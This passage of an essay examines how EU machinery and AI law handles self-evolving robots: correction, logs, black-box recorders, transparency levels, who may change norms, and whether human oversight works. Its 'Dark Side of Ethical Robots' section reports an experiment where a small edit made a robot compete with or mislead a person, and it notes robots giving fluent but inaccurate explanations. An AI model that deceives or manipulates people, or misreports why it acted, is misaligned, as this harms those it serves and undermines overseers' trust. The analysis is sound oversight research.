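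The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same date. Robots that reached the market before then under the previous law can stay on sale. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. The European Union amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not grant this request.

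### What a machine may learn, and who can correct it

The strictest rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. The maker has to build the control system of such a machine so that:

- the machine performs no action beyond its defined task and movement space
- its safety software can record data on safety-related decisions, which the maker must keep available for a year
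- it is possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) also sets a rule for all machinery: neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. The maker's risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

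The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that retrains itself during its shift surely qualifies, but one that runs a network its maker trained once and then froze may not. The phone-packing fleet falls between the two, because the robots supplied the data, but the training took place elsewhere and they received the results as updates.

Even if the hospital robot qualifies, the first rule does not prohibit the close pass, because a robot that passes thirty centimetres from a patient is still doing its job in its own corridor. The ban on hazardous changes is more useful, since a learned habit of passing close to patients could lead to a hazardous situation. But the maker can only apply this ban to habits it knows about. The delivery log would not have shown this one, and the porters would not have reported it.

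The rule on correction is short and doesn't specify who must be able to correct the machine, how quickly, or whether the maker must keep an earlier version to return to. A maker that needs three weeks to retrain a robot might well claim to comply.

Under the Regulation, a self-evolving machine should also, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". Operators are the people who run, adjust, clean, repair or move the machine. The Regulation protects a patient in the corridor from injury as an "exposed person", but doesn't require the maker to provide that patient with such an explanation. It also doesn't mention whether explanations must match the real cause of the behaviour, so a language model's fluent but inaccurate reason might be accepted.

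Mobile robots that work without a driver also need a supervisory function, which lets a supervisor receive information and alerts from a distance. The robot must not operate when this function is off. The supervisor may use it only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see the area where the robot is working.

It is sensible to stop someone who is watching robots through a camera from rewriting their rules at the same time. But the person most likely to see a robot pass close to someone then can't correct its behavior, and the engineers who can aren't watching. A hospital would have to connect the two itself, for example with a button that saves the last minute of recordings and sends it to a named engineer.

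### Which part an outsider checks

Makers can assess most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need an independent assessment. Two of them involve self-evolving machine-learning systems, but only those that ensure "safety functions", such as detecting a person and braking.

Suppose the hospital robot has a learned policy that chooses its path and a separate system that stops it just before a collision. If the stopping system also learns, an independent body has to assess it. The path policy is there to deliver trays, so the requirement probably doesn't cover it, even though it learned the close pass. An assessor could therefore approve the stopping system without examining how the robot behaves when it doesn't need to stop.

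Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, worry about the same boundary. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and warn that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could put such braking systems outside the strictest rules.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a more detailed duty on human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

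- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

All five concern a system in use. The article would let a nurse stop the hospital robot or overrule it on one delivery, but it doesn't mention changing what the robot has learned. The Machinery Regulation's single line about correction comes closer to covering such changes.

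Until July 2026, Article 14 was due to apply directly to machinery. Then *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and ended their direct application to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
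| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving machines |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, education and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | The matching requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

So Article 14 should apply directly to a surgical robot from August 2028, if it counts as a medical device, and indirectly to a delivery robot by the same date. According to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, makers in principle won't need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

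The new arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that the Machinery Regulation will apply for about eighteen months without the matching AI requirements. A robot sold in that period will need a stop control, logs and a way to be corrected, but its maker won't yet have to help overseers understand its limits or resist automation bias. Makers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

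The other weakness is that this route would not require the hospital to provide good oversight, although the maker of a delivery robot would have to make it possible. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's design requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which makes organisations that use high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laws on safety at work may fill part of the gap for staff, but they do less for patients.

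Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline comes under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining can make a robot treat patients quite differently without changing its hardware or network structure, so its maker could argue that the design hasn't changed.

### Updates to cars under UN Regulation 156

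UN Regulation 156, an international rule from 2020, covers software updates for cars in Europe. Manufacturers must run an audited system for managing updates. They must identify the approved software in each car by a number that inspectors can read, determine whether an update affects anything that authorities have approved, and check that it is compatible with the cars receiving it. They must also tell the car's user what the update changes.

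Regulation 156 comes closer than the Machinery Regulation to requiring rollback. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. But this applies only to failed installations. The software that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses had installed correctly, so a rule like this would not have required the company to restore the earlier version.

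### What an investigator can reconstruct

The Machinery Regulation requires several kinds of record, each with its own limits.

| Record | How long it lasts | What it would show about a close pass |
|---|---|---|
| Software the robot needs to operate safely | Available at all times | Which version is running now |
| Log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after each upload | Which version was running then |
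| Evidence of changes to software or settings | No period given | Whether somebody had altered the robot |
| Data on the safety system's decisions | One year | Whether the robot detected the patient and considered braking |

If a patient complained after eighteen months, an investigator could find out which safety software the robot had been running but perhaps not what it had decided. If the safety system never intervened, there might be no useful record even on the day of the incident, because the recording duty doesn't clearly cover the policy that chose the robot's path.

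The length of the period matters less for a fleet than for a single robot. One robot's one-year record would contain about two contacts with patients, too few to show a pattern, but the records of all forty robots would contain about 73. Somebody would have to combine those records, however. The five-year log and the one-year record exist to prove compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and neither gives patients or safety representatives a right to see the data.

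In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller record, which they called an ethical black box after the flight recorders in aircraft. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records a robot's sensor readings, motor actions and control decisions. They intend it for near misses as well as accidents, so it would suit close passes.

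*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that the box also store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the part that checks actions against rules. Investigators could then "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is a reasonable hope for the eldercare robot, because a record of its ten perceptions, the duty values for each action and the clause that determined the choice would let anyone repeat the decision on paper.

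It is too optimistic to expect the box's record to show why a robot acted if the robot runs on a neural network, because billions of activations don't explain a decision. The best substitute is to replay the event. If the box stored the camera images and the hospital kept the version of the policy the robot was running, engineers could replay the approach with and without the walking frame. Without that version, they could only test a robot that may have learned something else since.

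Winfield's group has also tried out the investigation. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident in which one of them was wearing a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers played investigators, who had to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and considered this testimony alongside the black box data.

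The interviews are necessary because a robot's data can't show what people saw, expected or intended. On the ward, the box might show that the robot passed a patient at walking pace, thirty centimetres away, but not that she had stopped walking to the day room because the robot frightened her. The data also wouldn't show where the fault came from. In the forklift example, a log might show that the system failed to recognise a person, but investigators would need the training records, which the maker holds, to find out whether poor training data was the cause.

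### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets separate transparency requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers, because these groups need different forms of transparency. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5, each with a testable requirement.

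For users, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. The user gets clear written information about how the system works.
2. The user also gets interactive training material.
3. The user can ask why the system has just done something.
4. The user can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

The shopping robot that answered questions about its rules would do well at levels 3 and 4. The step from level 3 to level 4 is the most valuable for an overseer, who can then test the robot before anyone is at risk. Level 5 may be less useful on a busy ward, where staff are likely to switch off the speaker if the robot keeps explaining itself.

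The standard doesn't set one level for every robot. When inviting bids, a hospital could specify level 4 for nurses and a higher level for investigators than for visitors. It would still have to test whether the explanations are true.

### When a small edit makes a robot behave badly

Each tool that lets an overseer improve a robot's conduct can also make it worse. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a person playing a simple game. The other had an "ethical layer" that predicted the results of its possible actions and chose the one best for the person. A small change to how this layer valued the results made the robot compete with the person or mislead her.

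To help somebody, any robot has to predict what she will do and know what is good or bad for her. It could use the same knowledge equally well to take advantage of her, so better predictions increase both the help a well-meaning robot can give and the harm a corrupted one can do.

The experiment took place in a small arena, and the people who changed the robot had built it themselves, so the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same to a commercial product. As a defence, Vanderelst and Winfield consider making a robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stop working if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse, that regulation backed by legislation is needed, and that people must always be responsible for a robot's conduct.

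Their conclusion seems right about dishonest makers, since whoever controls the server also controls the rules it approves, but it understates the server's value in ordinary cases. A check that refuses unapproved rules would stop a hurried supervisor from shortening the robot's clearance to save time. The Machinery Regulation requires protection against corruption of safety-critical software and evidence of any change, legitimate or not, but that evidence is useful only if somebody reads it.

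### Who has a claim to change a norm

Suppose the hospital robot now keeps a metre away from everyone, and several people want to change that.

The hospital owns the robot, knows the corridors and has to answer to its patients. But it gains from faster deliveries, while the patients bear most of the risk. Ownership is therefore a good reason to let the hospital choose the robot's routes and working hours, but a weaker reason to let it reduce the distance the robot keeps from patients.

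The users, nurses and patients, notice problems first, and some of their requests affect only themselves. The patient with poor eyesight who wants the robot to come close has a strong claim to decide how close it comes to her, but no claim to decide this for the man in the next bed. Users can also want things that others shouldn't have to accept. Tesla's customers could choose a setting that made their cars roll through stop signs, and pedestrians at those junctions had no say.

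Visitors and other bystanders have the least power. They haven't agreed to anything, have no account and may soon leave. They can't reasonably edit the rules, but they could have a visible way to stop the robot and report it. The hospital could also survey them before choosing its defaults, as Malle and colleagues did when they collected a community's norms.

The manufacturer knows the system best and can see faults across every hospital that uses the robot. The European Union makes the manufacturer solely responsible for assessing whether the system meets its requirements. But the manufacturer has a commercial interest in speed, and one update can change the conduct of thousands of robots overnight. A hospital should at least receive a list of changes in conduct before it installs an update, and be able to delay updates that don't fix a safety fault.

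Regulators can represent people who have no contract with anyone involved, and only regulators can force an unwilling manufacturer to comply. But they are poorly placed to decide how much clearance a robot should keep in a particular corridor, so their natural role is to set minimum requirements that nobody else can edit.

These claims fit together if the rule has layers. Say the regulator and manufacturer set a floor of 0.5 metres for a moving robot, the hospital sets a default of 1 metre, and each patient can ask for a distance of up to 1.5 metres. The robot uses the patient's own request if there is one and the default if there isn't, but never goes below the floor:

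| Person | Request | Distance the robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | None | 1.0 m |
| Patient who wants to reach her tray | 0.3 m | 0.5 m, then it stops and she reaches across |
| Nervous patient | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

The minimum distance is a protected norm, which nobody on the ward can remove. The upper limit matters too, because if one patient could demand five metres, the robot might never get down the corridor, and others would miss their medicine. Arkin's two-person rule suits changes to the hospital's default distance, provided that when a change shortens it, the second signature comes from someone who isn't responsible for delivery times.

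European law already forbids operators to make changes that could create a hazard, and it discourages changes that the manufacturer didn't plan. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change that creates or increases a risk counts as a "substantial modification" if it calls for new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change must reassess the whole product's conformity, except for linked machines that the change doesn't affect.

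Few hospitals could do that, so in practice they will edit only what the manufacturer has foreseen. This gives the manufacturer a good deal of control over norms that have little to do with engineering. If it offers a setting for distance but none for waiting until a patient has passed, the hospital can't easily make the robot wait, even if its patients want it to. The definition of a substantial modification also fails to cover changes that make the robot ruder or more frightening but don't call for any new protective device.

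### Whether the law can rely on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the best-known case against such laws in a 2022 article about government algorithms. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. If he is right, oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifts blame from the institutions that chose it to the employees who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

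The hospital could easily end up in this position. If a supervisor watched the forty robots one camera at a time, he would see a robot meet a walking frame in a narrow stretch only about once every four days. Even with a supervisor on duty, an active supervisory function and a working stop button, he would miss nearly every close pass. When a patient finally fell, the incident report would name whoever was at the screen. For this reason, Ståhl and Romani insist that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology.

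This criticism applies particularly to Article 14's treatment of automation bias. The article requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but being aware of it doesn't make a tired person more attentive.

Defenders of these laws can reply that Europe doesn't rely on the supervisor alone. The European Union requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving it orders. It treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, and it tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. The duty in Article 14 also applies to the maker's design, so an interface that nobody can use properly should count as the maker's failure. And if the human were removed, the close pass would remain and nobody could object to it.

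This reply is a sound objection to abandoning oversight, but it doesn't answer the charge that nobody checks whether oversight works. Green's own proposal answers it by requiring an institution to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it, then submit both to public review before using the algorithm. For the hospital robot, staff could gather this evidence over a month by staging twenty close passes without warning the supervisors. The hospital would count how many the supervisors report and time how long each correction takes to reach all forty robots.
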